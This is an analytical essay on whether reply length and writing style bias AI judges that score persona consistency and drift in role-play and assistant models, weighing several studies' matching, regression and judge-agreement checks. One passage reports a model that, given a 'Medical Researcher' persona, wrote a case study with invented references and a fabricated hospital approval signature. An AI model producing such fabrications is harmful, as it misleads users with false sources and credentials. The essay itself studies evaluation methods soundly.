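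A style that gives the judge less evidence may also lower the measured consistency of any persona with a strong trait. The judge in the factorial study must give a 3 when the evidence is weak. If a very organised speaker becomes too terse to show any planning, its Conscientiousness rating could fall from 5 to 3, even though it has done nothing disorganised.

Something similar may happen in long conversations. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models continued to describe their assigned persona accurately, but observers' ratings of how strongly they expressed it declined. The researchers say one possible explanation is that the neutral conversation partner gave the models little encouragement to show their traits. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) found the same difference between self-descriptions and observers' ratings in unscripted conversations with simulated students who had different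 ADHD profiles. When scripted prompts gave the students tasks relevant to their traits, the observers' ratings hardly declined. At least part of the decline therefore depended on how much opportunity the students had to show their traits.

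## Length and score in role-play and persona studies

A short reply gives a judge less evidence of a persona but also fewer chances to find a mistake, so length could raise or lower a persona score. Several research teams have checked whether their scores depend on length. The teams below compared texts that already differed in length, and usually in other ways too, rather than changing only the length of a persona's replies.

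### Averages for whole models

The simplest check is to compare each model's average reply length with its average score. In *DynSess*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had ten models play 100 characters, including celebrities and fictional characters. Each model continued a dialogue for ten turns with a simulated user, who was told to be lazy and to answer in 10 to 20 words. A judge model and three people rated the ten turns as a whole from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including role consistency.

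| Model | Tokens per reply | Role consistency, judge | Role consistency, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.8 | 4.73 | 3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 4.88 | 3.38 |
| Qwen-plus-character | 61.3 | 4.02 | 3.22 |
| MiniMax-M2-HER | 62.9 | 3.76 | 3.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 4.88 | 3.37 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro-character | 64.2 | 4.50 | 3.47 |
| Gemini-3-pro | 68.3 | 4.83 | 3.36 |
| Coser-70B | 69.7 | 3.34 | 3.09 |
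| DynSess-Character (DSPO) | 71.9 | 4.83 | 3.56 |
| DynSess-Character (GSRPO) | 79.8 | 4.87 | 3.46 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lengths are too similar to explain the differences in performance. The longest average is 38% above the shortest, which isn't negligible, but the table shows no clear relation between length and score. Across all ten models, the correlation between length and the judge's role-consistency score is 0.09. Without the two DynSess models, which the team trained itself, it is −0.41. Excluding the same two models changes the correlation between length and the human ratings from 0.31 to −0.30. Because both correlations change sign when two models are excluded, we can't determine from these data whether judges reward length.

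Even a stable correlation between models' average reply length and average score would be weak evidence of how length affects individual replies. Suppose every model scores 0.2 points higher when it writes a longer reply, but the best role-players happen to write short ones. Models with longer average replies could then have lower average scores, even though length raises every model's score. Coser-70B writes long replies and has the lowest score, but it may be worse at playing characters.

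The team trained the two DynSess models on the judge's own scores, so if the judge rewarded length, the models may have learned to write longer replies. One variant, DSPO, learned from pairs of dialogue segments in which the judge had scored one above the other. The other, GSRPO, produced new dialogues during training and learned from their scores. Its replies were the longest of all. Its average across the four criteria rose by 0.30 points over the starting model in the judge's scoring, but by only 0.03 in people's. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the replies are long because the model learned to move the story forward rather than answer passively. They don't report the starting model's reply length, so we can't tell how much longer the replies became.

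Ji and colleagues provide similar averages over a much wider range of lengths. Their eight models averaged between 603 and 1,708 words per turn across conversations with and without a persona. The judge also rated, from 0 to 100, how well each model reflected the perspective and experience of its assigned role. GPT-5.4 wrote the most by far but came second to last, at 68.0. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the least and came second, at 76.3. The correlation between length and rating across the eight models is about 0.04. This comparison has the same weakness as the one in *DynSess*, but it makes it unlikely that length alone produces a high persona rating.

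### Comparing conversations of similar length

Researchers can check whether an improvement is just extra length by comparing conversations of similar length. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for an assistant model, MiMo-V2-Flash, before and after extra training. In this study, the simulated users have the personas, and they bring the assistant problems such as whether to repay a mortgage early. The judge scores how well the assistant handles the task, so the results concern the length-matching method and the judge's response to length, not persona fidelity.

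Training raised the assistant's average score from 60.4% to 76.1% and made its output 57% longer. To test whether the extra length explained the higher score, Lv and colleagues sorted all 828 conversations by length, divided them into four equal groups and compared the two versions of the model within each group.

| Length of assistant's text | Conversations before / after training | Average before | Average after | Gain |
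|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7,700 characters | 144 / 63 | 37.1% | 61.8% | +24.8 |
| 7,700 to 13,900 | 117 / 90 | 71.8% | 80.0% | +8.2 |
| 13,900 to 22,800 | 111 / 96 | 76.6% | 83.8% | +7.2 |
| Over 22,800 | 42 / 165 | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |

The gains within the groups average 12.3 points, but they would be close to zero if length alone had produced the improvement. By this rough control for length, about 3.4 of the original 15.7 points come from the move toward longer conversations.

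The table also shows that more text doesn't always go with a higher score. Scores for both versions rise from the first group to the third, then fall by about 10 points in the fourth. The assistant may have got stuck in the very long conversations, or they may come from harder tasks. Either way, a general claim that judges like or dislike length would be wrong for part of the range.

Lv and colleagues also fitted a regression, which estimates each factor's contribution while holding the others constant. On a scale from 0 to 1, training added 0.087, or 8.7 points, and each doubling of length added about 0.039. The adjusted gain from training is smaller than the 12.3 points from the four groups, partly because the regression assumes that every doubling has the same effect, which the group results show is false.

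The regression splits the total gain of 0.157 into a training effect and a length effect, which leaves 0.070 for length. For the length effect to be that large, the trained model's typical conversation, measured by the average logarithm of length, would have to be about 3.5 times as long as before, but total output grew by only 57%. The likely explanation is that some of the untrained model's conversations were empty or nearly empty. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 characters to 1,000 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 100,000. Much of the apparent reward for length may therefore be a penalty for hardly answering at all.

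Such failures could distort the results for the shortest group, so Lv and colleagues removed conversations that had no output or had reached the 25-turn limit. This left 45 conversations from before training and 39 from after, and the gain in this group rose to 29.6 points. The result strengthens their case, but the two sets may still contain different tasks. A short conversation from one version might be about a simple question, while a short one from the other might be a failed attempt at a difficult question.

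### Pairs of equal length

Ji and colleagues could avoid that problem because they had every model do each task twice, once with a persona and once without. The personas were mostly jobs, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and the tasks came from real users' requests. For each criterion that suited a task, such as expert depth, a model wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions, and the judge answered them for both responses. The share of questions that a response passed determined its score on that criterion, from 1 to 5.

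The models wrote more when they had a persona, especially the four from the Qwen family. Ji and colleagues therefore tested on that family whether the personas had improved the answers or only lengthened them. They used two methods:

1. They kept only the pairs in which the response with the persona was between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the one without. If the response without a persona had 500 words, for example, the other had to have between 400 and 600. They then averaged the differences in score over these pairs.
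2. They kept all the pairs and fitted a regression of the difference in score on the difference in log length:

$$\Delta s_i = \alpha + \beta\,\big(\ln L_i^{\text{persona}} - \ln L_i^{\text{none}}\big) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta s_i$ is the score with the persona minus the score without it for pair $i$, the two $L_i$ are the lengths of the responses, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual. The slope $\beta$ shows how the gain changes with extra length. The intercept $\alpha$ is the predicted gain when the two responses are equally long. The logarithm makes 200 words against 100 count the same as 1,000 against 500.

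| Score | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
| Procedural completeness | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
| Domain correctness | +0.373 | +0.305 | +0.126 |
| Task consistency across turns | +0.333 | +0.329 | +0.121 |
| Absence of unsupported claims | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

The gain in expert depth falls by half with matching and by almost two thirds with regression, but it doesn't disappear. Procedural completeness loses about two thirds of its gain with either method. All four positive effects remain statistically significant in the regression, while the small loss on unsupported claims does not. (The paper's text at one point gives the regression values for expert depth and procedural completeness as if they came from the matched pairs.)

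For domain correctness and task consistency, matching hardly changes the gains, but regression removes about two thirds of them. Both methods should estimate the gain at roughly equal length, so either the straight line doesn't fit the pairs of similar length or those pairs are unusual. They may well be unusual, because Ji and colleagues added constraints to the requests, and some of these set a number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Such a limit would keep both responses to a similar length, so the matched pairs may contain more of these tasks than the full set does. In a separate test, the effect on these two scores also changed sign with two of the four judges, so neither estimate is strong evidence.

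Ji and colleagues used fixed rules instead of a judge to check whether responses obeyed the added constraints. Personas reduced the models' odds of obeying a constraint to about an eighth of their level without a persona. Adjusting for response length changed this odds ratio only from 0.124 to 0.127, so length explains almost none of the reduction.

None of the scores in the table measures persona fidelity. A response with a cardiologist persona earns points if an expert would find its guideline thorough, whether or not it sounds like a cardiologist. Ji and colleagues rated style and embodiment of the role, but only for responses with a persona, so those ratings have no baseline without a persona and are not adjusted for length.

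### Length as part of the persona's effect

Ji and colleagues treat length as a mediator rather than a nuisance to remove, because the persona itself makes the model write more. In their account, a model playing an expert elaborates, which produces deeper answers but also more unsupported claims. A hand count of 321 failures from the largest Qwen model fits this account. About a third were unsupported statistics, and a quarter were named people, products or institutions.

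One of their cases shows how controlling for length can discard a persona's effect. A user asked for a detailed medical case study with references to images. Without a persona, the model refused. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the case study, including invented references and a hospital's approval signature. Its score for expert depth rose from 1 to 5, and its score for avoiding unsupported claims fell from 5 to 2.6. A short refusal and a long case study would almost certainly fall outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so matching would drop the pair, even though the persona's effect was to make the model do the task.

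The effect may not have operated through length, even if length is called a mediator. The average loss on unsupported claims was only 0.06 points to begin with, and it wasn't significant for two of the four Qwen models. An effect this small can vanish after many kinds of adjustment. A third factor could also affect both length and score. For example, a task that calls for statistics may lead to longer answers and more unsupported numbers, even if the added length itself doesn't lower the score.

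### A regression with invented numbers

The same difficulty arises when researchers use regression to correct a persona score for length. Suppose a judge scores 40 of Ines's replies, 20 from early in a conversation and 20 from late in it. Each row below covers ten replies, and all the numbers are invented.

| Replies | Words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Early, shorter | 40 | 4.2 |
| Early, longer | 80 | 4.6 |
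| Late, shorter | 20 | 3.6 |
| Late, longer | 40 | 4.0 |

Her average falls from 4.4 to 3.8, a loss of 0.6. The following equation fits the table exactly:

$$\text{score} = 4.2 - 0.2\,\text{late} + 0.4\,\log_2(\text{words}/40)$$

The variable "late" is 1 for late replies and 0 for early ones. Each halving of length lowers the score by 0.4 points. Late replies are on average half as long as early ones, so length accounts for 0.4 points of the loss and 0.2 remain. Matching replies by length also gives a loss of 0.2 points, since 40-word replies score 4.2 early in the conversation and 4.0 late in it.

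The correction is right if Ines writes less only because her partner does, and the judge scores longer replies higher regardless of content. In that case, she lost 0.2 points because of her character and the other 0.4 because of the judge's bias toward length.

Now suppose that her description says she can't talk about bees without telling a story. Her 80-word replies contain a story, but by the end of the conversation she has stopped telling them. The judge ignores length and gives 4.6 to the replies with a story because they fit the description better. The table could look the same, and the regression would again attribute 0.4 points to length, but this time the whole 0.6-point drop would be a real loss of character. Correcting for length would hide two thirds of the drift that the researcher wanted to find.

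Matching fails for the same reason. It compares early replies without a story to late replies without a story, so it leaves out the change being studied. A larger sample wouldn't help either, because these replies lose their stories as they get shorter. Separating the two effects would require 40-word replies with a story or 80-word replies without one.

### Why the sign depends on the scoring rule

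In Ji and colleagues' results, length appears to raise some scores and lower another, although the same judge gave all of them. The checklists may explain this, since the questions on expert depth and completeness reward including content such as a discussion of trade-offs, while those on unsupported claims reward leaving such claims out.

Persona rubrics combine the two in different proportions. The *DynSess* rubric starts every dialogue at 3, described as a bare pass, and asks the judge to look for reasons to go lower or higher. For role consistency, the reasons to deduct include a character who fades into a generic assistant, contradicts its own values or gives up its stance when provoked. A score of 5 requires a personality that shows different sides in different situations. According to the paper, the score is

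$$s = \operatorname{clip}\Big(b + \sum_{c \in E} w_c,\ 1,\ 5\Big)$$

where $b$ is the baseline, $E$ is the set of criteria for which the judge found evidence, $w_c$ is the positive or negative weight of criterion $c$, and "clip" keeps the result between 1 and 5. Longer dialogues give the judge more material for both kinds of evidence. But each criterion counts only once, so a character who has already contradicted its values loses nothing more by doing so again. The printed prompt is also looser than the formula. It asks the judge to pick a whole number after writing its reasons, which leaves the weighing to the judge.

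Some criteria depend on the number of turns rather than the length of each reply. The *DynSess* rubric for human-likeness deducts points if very similar sentence structures appear at least twice. If each of a character's replies had a 10% chance of opening with the same gesture, that opening would appear at least twice in 26% of ten-turn dialogues and 97% of fifty-turn ones. The same habit would therefore nearly always trigger the deduction in the longer dialogue. The rubric also deliberately penalizes replies that become wordy, so a long reply can lose points for its length.

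Length lowers scores most when a judge subtracts points for every flaw. If a character makes one slip per 200 words and the judge deducts 5 points out of 100 for each, a 400-word dialogue scores 90 and a 2,000-word dialogue scores 50. A holistic judge, which gives a single rating for the general impression, may score the two similarly because the rate of slips is the same. It may even score the longer dialogue higher because it includes more of the character's memories, habits and opinions.

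### Corrections built into the score

Researchers who deduct points for each flaw can give longer dialogues an allowance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do so in *CoSER*, the role-play project that also produced Coser-70B. In general form, such a score is

$$S = \operatorname{clip}(100 - D + \lambda n,\ 0,\ 100)$$

where $D$ is the total deduction, $n$ is the length of the dialogue in turns, and $\lambda$ is the number of points returned per turn.

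The allowance cancels the effect of length only for a speaker who loses exactly $\lambda$ points per turn. With an invented allowance of 1 point, a speaker who loses 3 points per turn scores 80 after ten turns and 20 after forty. One who loses 1.5 points per turn scores 95 after ten turns and 80 after forty. Anyone who loses less than 1 point per turn stays at 100, however long the dialogue is, so the score doesn't distinguish between the best speakers. Dividing the deductions by the number of turns would remove the effect of length for speakers with a constant rate of flaws, but a single serious break in character would then count for less in a longer dialogue.

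Designers who use general ratings have usually worried instead that judges favour longer responses. In *PingPong*, an early role-play benchmark, Gusev (2024) had two judge models rate every turn of 64 conversations for character consistency, entertainment and fluency. Gusev assumed that both language models and people favour longer texts, so the benchmark lowered a model's overall score if its median message was longer than the median for all models.

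The length penalty changed which model ranked first in English. Claude 3 Opus had the highest overall score before the penalty, 4.71, but its messages were about two and a half times as long as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 4.65. The penalty lowered Opus to 4.56 and left Sonnet at 4.65. In Russian, Opus lost 0.18 points and fell from second place to joint last among the ten models listed. It lost more in Russian than in English even though its Russian messages were shorter, presumably because the other models also wrote shorter messages in Russian. A model's corrected score can therefore change when the benchmark adds or removes other models.

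A fixed penalty of this kind lowers Opus's score by the same amount whether Opus gained its lead from length alone or used the extra space for jokes and details that suited its characters. Opus also had the highest character-consistency rating of the ten English models listed, 4.75 against Sonnet's 4.74. Gusev applied the penalty only to the average of the three criteria, so the published figures don't show how much the consistency rating depended on length.

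## Checks against text statistics, other judges and human raters

Even after a correction for length, a score still depends on the judge's assessment of everything else. Researchers can also compare the score with counts from the text, other judges' scores or people's ratings. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, made the first two of these comparisons for coding assistants.

### An unrelated question during a coding session

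The persona in this study is the default helpful assistant. When asked its favourite programming language in a new chat, the assistant often says that it has no preferences. After hours of work on code, it may answer "Python".

Twenty-nine volunteers donated records of 57 long working sessions with Claude Code or Codex CLI, two tools that let a model edit files and run programs. Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one of these sessions, which has 1,242 user turns, and two models on all 57. Each measurement had four steps:

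1. Copy the session's text up to a chosen point.
2. Give the copy to the model under test, ask it to set the coding aside, and ask one unrelated question.
3. Have a judge score the answer, then discard the copy, so that the question can't influence later measurements.
4. Repeat the procedure with meaningless filler text that has the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw only the question and the answer. It gave a 3 for a fully hedged assistant reply and a 0 for a first-person claim without any hedge. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session:

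$$\Delta(t,M)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\bar J^{\text{filler}}_{t,p}-\bar J^{\text{real}}_{t,p}\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $t$ is the point in the session, $P$ is the set of questions, and $\bar J$ is the average score for a question. A positive gap means the real session moved the model away from the assistant register. The main results use five questions about coding and are averaged over 12 points in the session.

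Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. The largest gap, 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, comes from a single point in the session. The gaps for the other 22 models ranged from −0.15 to 0.83.

"Drift" here means a difference from the filler condition, whether or not it grows over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after the first message. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. The real context seems to change the register almost at once, so it is hard to describe the drift as a gradual loss of the persona.

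A small gap also doesn't guarantee a stable assistant. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so its assistant register was already weak and couldn't drop much further. Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same gap, −0.03, but scored above 2.6 in both conditions.

### What the filler leaves uncontrolled

The filler matches the length of the model's input but not of its output, and the judge reads only the output.

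In another test in the same study, Ding and colleagues asked models for a single command, with no introduction or formatting. The median reply from four Claude models was 2.3 to 7.9 times as long after the real session as after filler. The increase was almost the same when they kept only the pairs in which both replies obeyed the format. Length was measured by counting characters, so no judge could have distorted these figures.

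The study reports such ratios for the command task but not for the questions that the judge scored. If the answers to those questions also changed in length, the drift gap still includes any effect of length on the judge. We can't guess the direction of that effect, because a disclaimer followed by a survey of five programming languages is longer than an answer that names Python and gives a reason, but a model may also write three paragraphs about Python.

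### Six counts and a judge that agrees with them

To check the judge, Ding and colleagues computed six features of each answer by fixed rules:

- hedging phrases, such as "as an AI", per 100 characters
- expressive phrases, such as "I prefer", per 100 characters
- whether the answer names a concrete choice from a fixed list, uses an expressive phrase and contains no hedge
- the number of em dashes
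- the number of blank lines between paragraphs
- the logarithm of the answer's length

Ding and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of features along which the answers differ most. For 600 answers from one model, this mix accounted for 35% of the variation. The judge had more often scored answers as drifted when they were further along it. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that the drift is a real change in the answers and not merely a product of the judge's scoring.

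The match with the counts rules out a judge that scores at random or finds differences where the texts have none. But a judge could still agree with the mix while scoring the wrong difference. For example, a judge that ignores preferences and deducts a point for every em dash could agree, because the dash count is one of the six features. So could a judge that responds only to length or to paragraph breaks.

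Part of the agreement also arises because the counts use much of the judge's definition of drift, though not its scores. The judge gives its lowest score to a committed first-person claim with no hedge, and the third feature detects nearly the same thing.

The hedging feature also depends on length. One disclaimer in a 200-character answer gives 0.5 hedges per 100 characters. If the same disclaimer comes with another 600 characters of explanation, the figure falls to 0.125. The paper's text doesn't give the weight of each feature in the mix or the correlation between the mix and the judge's scores, so the contribution of length is unknown.

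A more useful analysis would use the same six counts to test whether, among answers with equal hedging and commitment, those with more dashes, breaks or words get lower scores. If they do, the judge is responding to features outside its rubric. Ding and colleagues released the individual answers and scores, so another team could run this comparison without generating new data.

### When register is the persona

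A good reply to this criticism is that Ding and colleagues define drift as a change of register and explicitly don't assume that the model has an underlying identity. By that definition, a judge that lowers its score because the register changed is working correctly. The same applies when a persona description specifies a style, such as "writes in full, courteous sentences".

The reply applies to hedging and first-person claims but not to length, dashes or line breaks, which the descriptions of the four scores don't mention. A judge that lowers a hedged answer's score because of its layout would still be wrong.

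It also makes the study weaker evidence about surface style than it first appears. "I don't have preferences" and "Python" are different answers, so the model changed what it said as well as how it said it. We can learn little from the results about what would happen if Ines gave the same advice in a more casual voice.

The judge's scores are also noisy at this level of detail. Two printed answers from Sonnet 4.5, both given after filler, open with the same disclaimer and then praise Python in similar terms, but one received a 3 and the other a 2. The printed versions stop at 200 characters, so the answers may differ later on, but the one-point gap is more than three times the 0.30 threshold.

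Ding and colleagues came closer to testing style when they tried to restore the assistant register by inserting a short exchange before the question. An exchange that reminded the model it was an AI without preferences and showed it how to answer with a bare command raised Claude Sonnet 5's average from 1.54 to 2.91. This is not surprising, since the reminder nearly states what the judge rewards. But exchanges of the same form that didn't mention identity also helped. Unit conversions answered with a bare number raised the average to 2.00, terse note headings to 1.90, and short numbered lists to 2.16.

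Something other than the reminder's content therefore raised the score by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points. The terse examples may have made the model's next answers shorter and plainer, and the judge may have scored them higher for that. Alternatively, any new instruction may bring the disclaimers back, in which case the higher score is correct under the rubric. Measuring the length and hedging of these answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

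### Counting the style that a persona should have

Text statistics are more informative when the persona description specifies what they should be. Konnelly and colleagues designed their personas for this purpose, as simulated customers with set levels of hedging, politeness and so on.

Their first measure is the statistical profile of spelling and function words. The score is the probability that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas. Personas with explicit feature levels scored up to 0.67.

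The second measure asks whether the personas differ in the way their descriptions require. For each feature, Konnelly and colleagues compared the order of the specified levels with the order of the observed rates, using Kendall's $\tau_b$:

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_x)(C+D+T_y)}}$$

$C$ is the number of persona pairs in the same order on both lists, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. $T_x$ is the number of pairs tied only on the specified level, and $T_y$ is the number tied only on the observed rate. Suppose three personas should hedge rarely, sometimes and often, and they produce 1, 5 and 4 hedges per 100 words. Two pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, so $\tau_b$ is 1/3.

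| Model playing the customer | Adjectives and sample phrases | Explicit feature levels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o Realtime (voice) | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Two settings of Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Gemma model also stayed near zero. For the other six, explicit levels improved both measures. With Claude Opus 5, agreement with the specified order rose from 0.08 to 0.77 for hedging and from 0.44 to 0.83 for message length. Some of the improvement comes from direct rules against sounding like an assistant, which the explicit version also contained. In a test with GPT-5 mini, removing these rules lowered overall adherence from 0.62 to 0.49, still well above the 0.18 for adjectives.

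When a persona's description specifies hedging, length and politeness, counts of these features could settle whether a judge's lower style score is warranted. If all three still match the description, something else must explain the judge's report of a change of voice.

The published measure isn't ready for this use, however, because it totals each feature over whole conversations and can't separate an early style from a late one. It also uses only the order of the personas. If three customers who hedge 1, 2 and 4 times per 100 words all cut their hedging in half, $\tau_b$ stays at 1. A drift that affects every persona equally, such as a general slide into casual writing, would go undetected. Researchers would have to compare the actual rates across turns.

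Length also complicates the first measure. Personas were easier to tell apart when conversations were longer, with a correlation of 0.79, though this is based on only five customer-service agents. When Konnelly and colleagues cut every conversation to a common length, as short as 150 characters, the advantage of explicit levels remained.

The study doesn't compare these measures with a judge's ratings of the same conversations. In a small human check, two annotators compared ten pairs of transcripts per model and said which version they preferred, if either. Their preferences broadly followed the largest and smallest effects. But for Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning effort, the first measure had improved by only 0.001, and the annotators still had a definite preference in 62% of cases, in favour of the explicit levels. They may have noticed something that the counts don't measure. Writing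 can also score well on the counts when readers find it wooden, such as when a polite customer keeps repeating "Thank you so much!"

### Choices that no judge has to read

Another way to check a judge is to measure the same persona with a method in which wording can't matter. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, did this for models that play the user in a conversation. The researchers measured six traits, including assertiveness and respectfulness, in three ways:

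- The model rated itself, in character, on 18 questionnaire items. It did this five times with the items in a different order.
- It chose what to do in 30 everyday situations. Every option had a fixed score from 1 to 5, so a lookup table produced the result.
- It wrote free answers to 18 questions about its behaviour, and a judge scored each answer three times.

Under the judge's instructions, vivid writing, wording and length must not affect the score. Scenario choices have no wording to judge, so they are a useful comparison.

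Some personas came from the Personality Database, a website where people vote on the traits of characters and public figures. The others each came from a single real conversation in one of two collections, WildChat and LMSYS. The table shows how well each method agreed with the self-ratings, averaged over the six traits. The concordance coefficient resembles a correlation, but it also falls when one set of scores is higher overall or more spread out than the other.

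| Source of personas | Choices: correlation / concordance | Judged answers: correlation / concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Personality Database | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.59 |
| WildChat | 0.79 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.49 |
| LMSYS | 0.69 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.42 |

The judged answers agree less well with the self-ratings in every row. Zhang and colleagues expected this because judges add noise. The judges' sensitivity to style could be part of that noise, but the two methods also use different questions, and recounting one's behaviour is a different task from choosing an option.

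The second number in each cell matters more for drift than the first. If $x$ is the self-rating and $y$ the judged score, the concordance coefficient is

$$\rho_c=\frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2}$$

where $s_{xy}$ is the covariance, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances, and the bars mark averages. Suppose four personas rate themselves 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge who dislikes their casual writing gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is a perfect 1, because the order and the spacing are the same. The concordance is only 0.71. A correlation can therefore be high even if a judge takes a full point off every persona for style.

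The drop from correlation to concordance was 0.12 to 0.18 for judged answers and 0.05 to 0.08 for choices. A general penalty or bonus for style would produce this pattern, as would a judge that avoids the ends of the scale. For respectfulness in WildChat, the judged answers had a correlation of 0.79 and a concordance of 0.43, while the choices had 0.88 and 0.84. But judges are not the only source of the mismatch, because for assertiveness the choices had the larger drop, from 0.75 to 0.43.

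Because the same model produced all three sets of scores, a bias in how it responds could inflate their agreement. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked whether scores for the same trait agreed across methods more than scores for different traits agreed with one another. They did in 63% to 75% of the tests, depending on the collection. This check would detect a bias that moved all six traits together, but it could miss a style effect on a single trait, as when hedging makes a speaker seem less assertive. The researchers say they can't exclude bias from the shared model.

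They also didn't vary the wording of any answer, so their instruction to ignore wording may work well or not at all. As with multiple-choice questions about a persona, if choices stayed steady while scores for written answers fell, that would suggest style affects the scores but wouldn't prove it.

### What agreement between judges can establish

Many studies answer doubts about a judge by adding a second one. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 rescore 190 answers from 19 models. The two judges gave identical scores 61.1% of the time and were within one point of each other 93.7% of the time. Some of that would happen by chance. Cohen's $\kappa$ adjusts for this:

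$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of identical scores and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The reported $\kappa$ of 0.42 implies a $p_e$ of about 33%. The two judges' rankings of the answers correlated at 0.75, and both judges found an average drift gap of 0.32.

These numbers show that Sonnet's scores are not peculiar to Sonnet. They don't show that the scores measure the right thing. Suppose two judges score an answer as

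$$s_1=q+x+e_1,\qquad s_2=q+x+e_2$$

where $q$ is the part due to persona fit, $x$ is the part due to style, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are each judge's own errors. If all the parts are independent and the errors are equally large, the correlation between the judges is

$$\frac{V_q+V_x}{V_q+V_x+V_e}$$

with $V$ for the variance of each part. The correlation is 0.75 if $V_q$ is 3, $V_x$ is 0 and $V_e$ is 1. It is also 0.75 if $V_q$ is 0 and $V_x$ is 3, when neither judge is measuring persona fit at all. A third and a fourth judge with the same bias would change nothing. Language models learn from overlapping texts, so shared tastes in writing are a realistic worry.

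Judges can also agree on a wrong result because they scored the same unrepresentative answers. Sonnet's and GPT-5's scores both gave DeepSeek V3 a drift gap of −1.00, which would mean that the real session had made the model much more assistant-like. Each judge had scored only five answers per condition, from a provider that sometimes returned empty text. When Ding and colleagues collected 125 answers per condition, the gaps were +0.44 and +0.54, so the earlier result had the wrong sign.

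For Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet initially found a gap of +0.80 and GPT-5 found one of −0.20, but with more answers the gaps were +0.90 and +0.82. Part of the apparent disagreement arose because GPT-5's output was cut off, so judges' scores can conflict without the judges assessing the persona differently.

On the full set of 57 sessions, judges disagreed about the direction of Claude Sonnet 5's average gap. It was about +0.17 with the Sonnet judge and −0.12 with a GPT judge, and the pooled estimate from five judges was 0.037, about 1% of the scale. Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement here, because the same answers can't have drifted in both directions under one rubric. Two of the persona effects that Ji and colleagues measured also changed sign between judges.

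Ding and colleagues respond by relying on relative results. Every judge family gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 larger gaps than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. That claim is sounder than any single average, but judges could also agree on the order because they share a sensitivity to style. If three models shift their style by 1, 3 and 6 units without losing any character, a judge that deducts 0.1 points per unit will give gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and one that deducts 0.2 will give gaps of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2. Both judges would rank the models in the same order despite giving different gaps for each.

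Zhang and colleagues also found that replacing the judge had little effect. The average results from three judges differed by only 0.019. But all three read the same answers under the same rubric, so the test is stronger evidence that the scores are stable than that they are accurate.

A task with a known right answer provides better evidence. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* used such a task, pairing replies with the wrong profile when the researchers knew which profile had produced each reply. A judge could still identify the right profile from style alone if the profiles had led the models to write differently.

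### Comparing judges with people

Identifying a speaker also has a right answer, and people can attempt it. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two-turn exchanges from novels, Chinese screenplays and educational videos. The reader learns who spoke first and must choose the second speaker from four described characters or, for the videos, from five levels of expertise. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people.

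In their case studies, Zhou and colleagues found that models often misread examples that people consider trivial. They suspect that models concentrate on surface cues such as speaking style, while people interpret the situation. If so, a judge might take Ines's casual answer for someone else's even though the facts and the rueful admission fit her. But the researchers based this interpretation on individual cases and didn't test it by rewriting the lines in another style to see whether the models changed their answers.

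Style is sometimes relevant in this task. The videos show experts explaining a subject to listeners such as a child, a teenager or a student, so a model would be right to use the difficulty of the language as a clue to who the listener is.

The gap between people and models is probably wider in this benchmark than in ordinary dialogue. Zhou and colleagues discarded every exchange in which a strong model, Qwen-max, assigned more than 50% confidence to the right answer. This and a filter for very short lines left 28,565 of more than 110,000 exchanges. The remaining examples were therefore selected to be hard for at least one language model, but not to be hard for people. The wrong options were also characters whose descriptions resembled the right speaker's. Several models nearly always had the right speaker among their top two choices. The models date from 2025, so current judges may do better.

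Recognising a speaker is only a precondition for rating how well someone plays a role, so direct comparisons of ratings are more relevant. In the *DynSess* figures for ten role-playing models, the judge's average scores for role consistency correlate at 0.86 with people's. But the judge's averages span 1.54 points while people's span only 0.47, and the judge's are about 1.1 points higher on average. The judge therefore ranks the models in roughly the same order as people do but exaggerates the differences between them. If it also exaggerates differences due to style, a half-point drop in its score might correspond to a drop that people would barely notice.

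Human raters may share the judge model's preference for longer or livelier replies, so agreement between them doesn't show that either judged consistency separately from style. Human ratings are a better standard than a second model's only if the raters know whether style should count for the persona they are rating.

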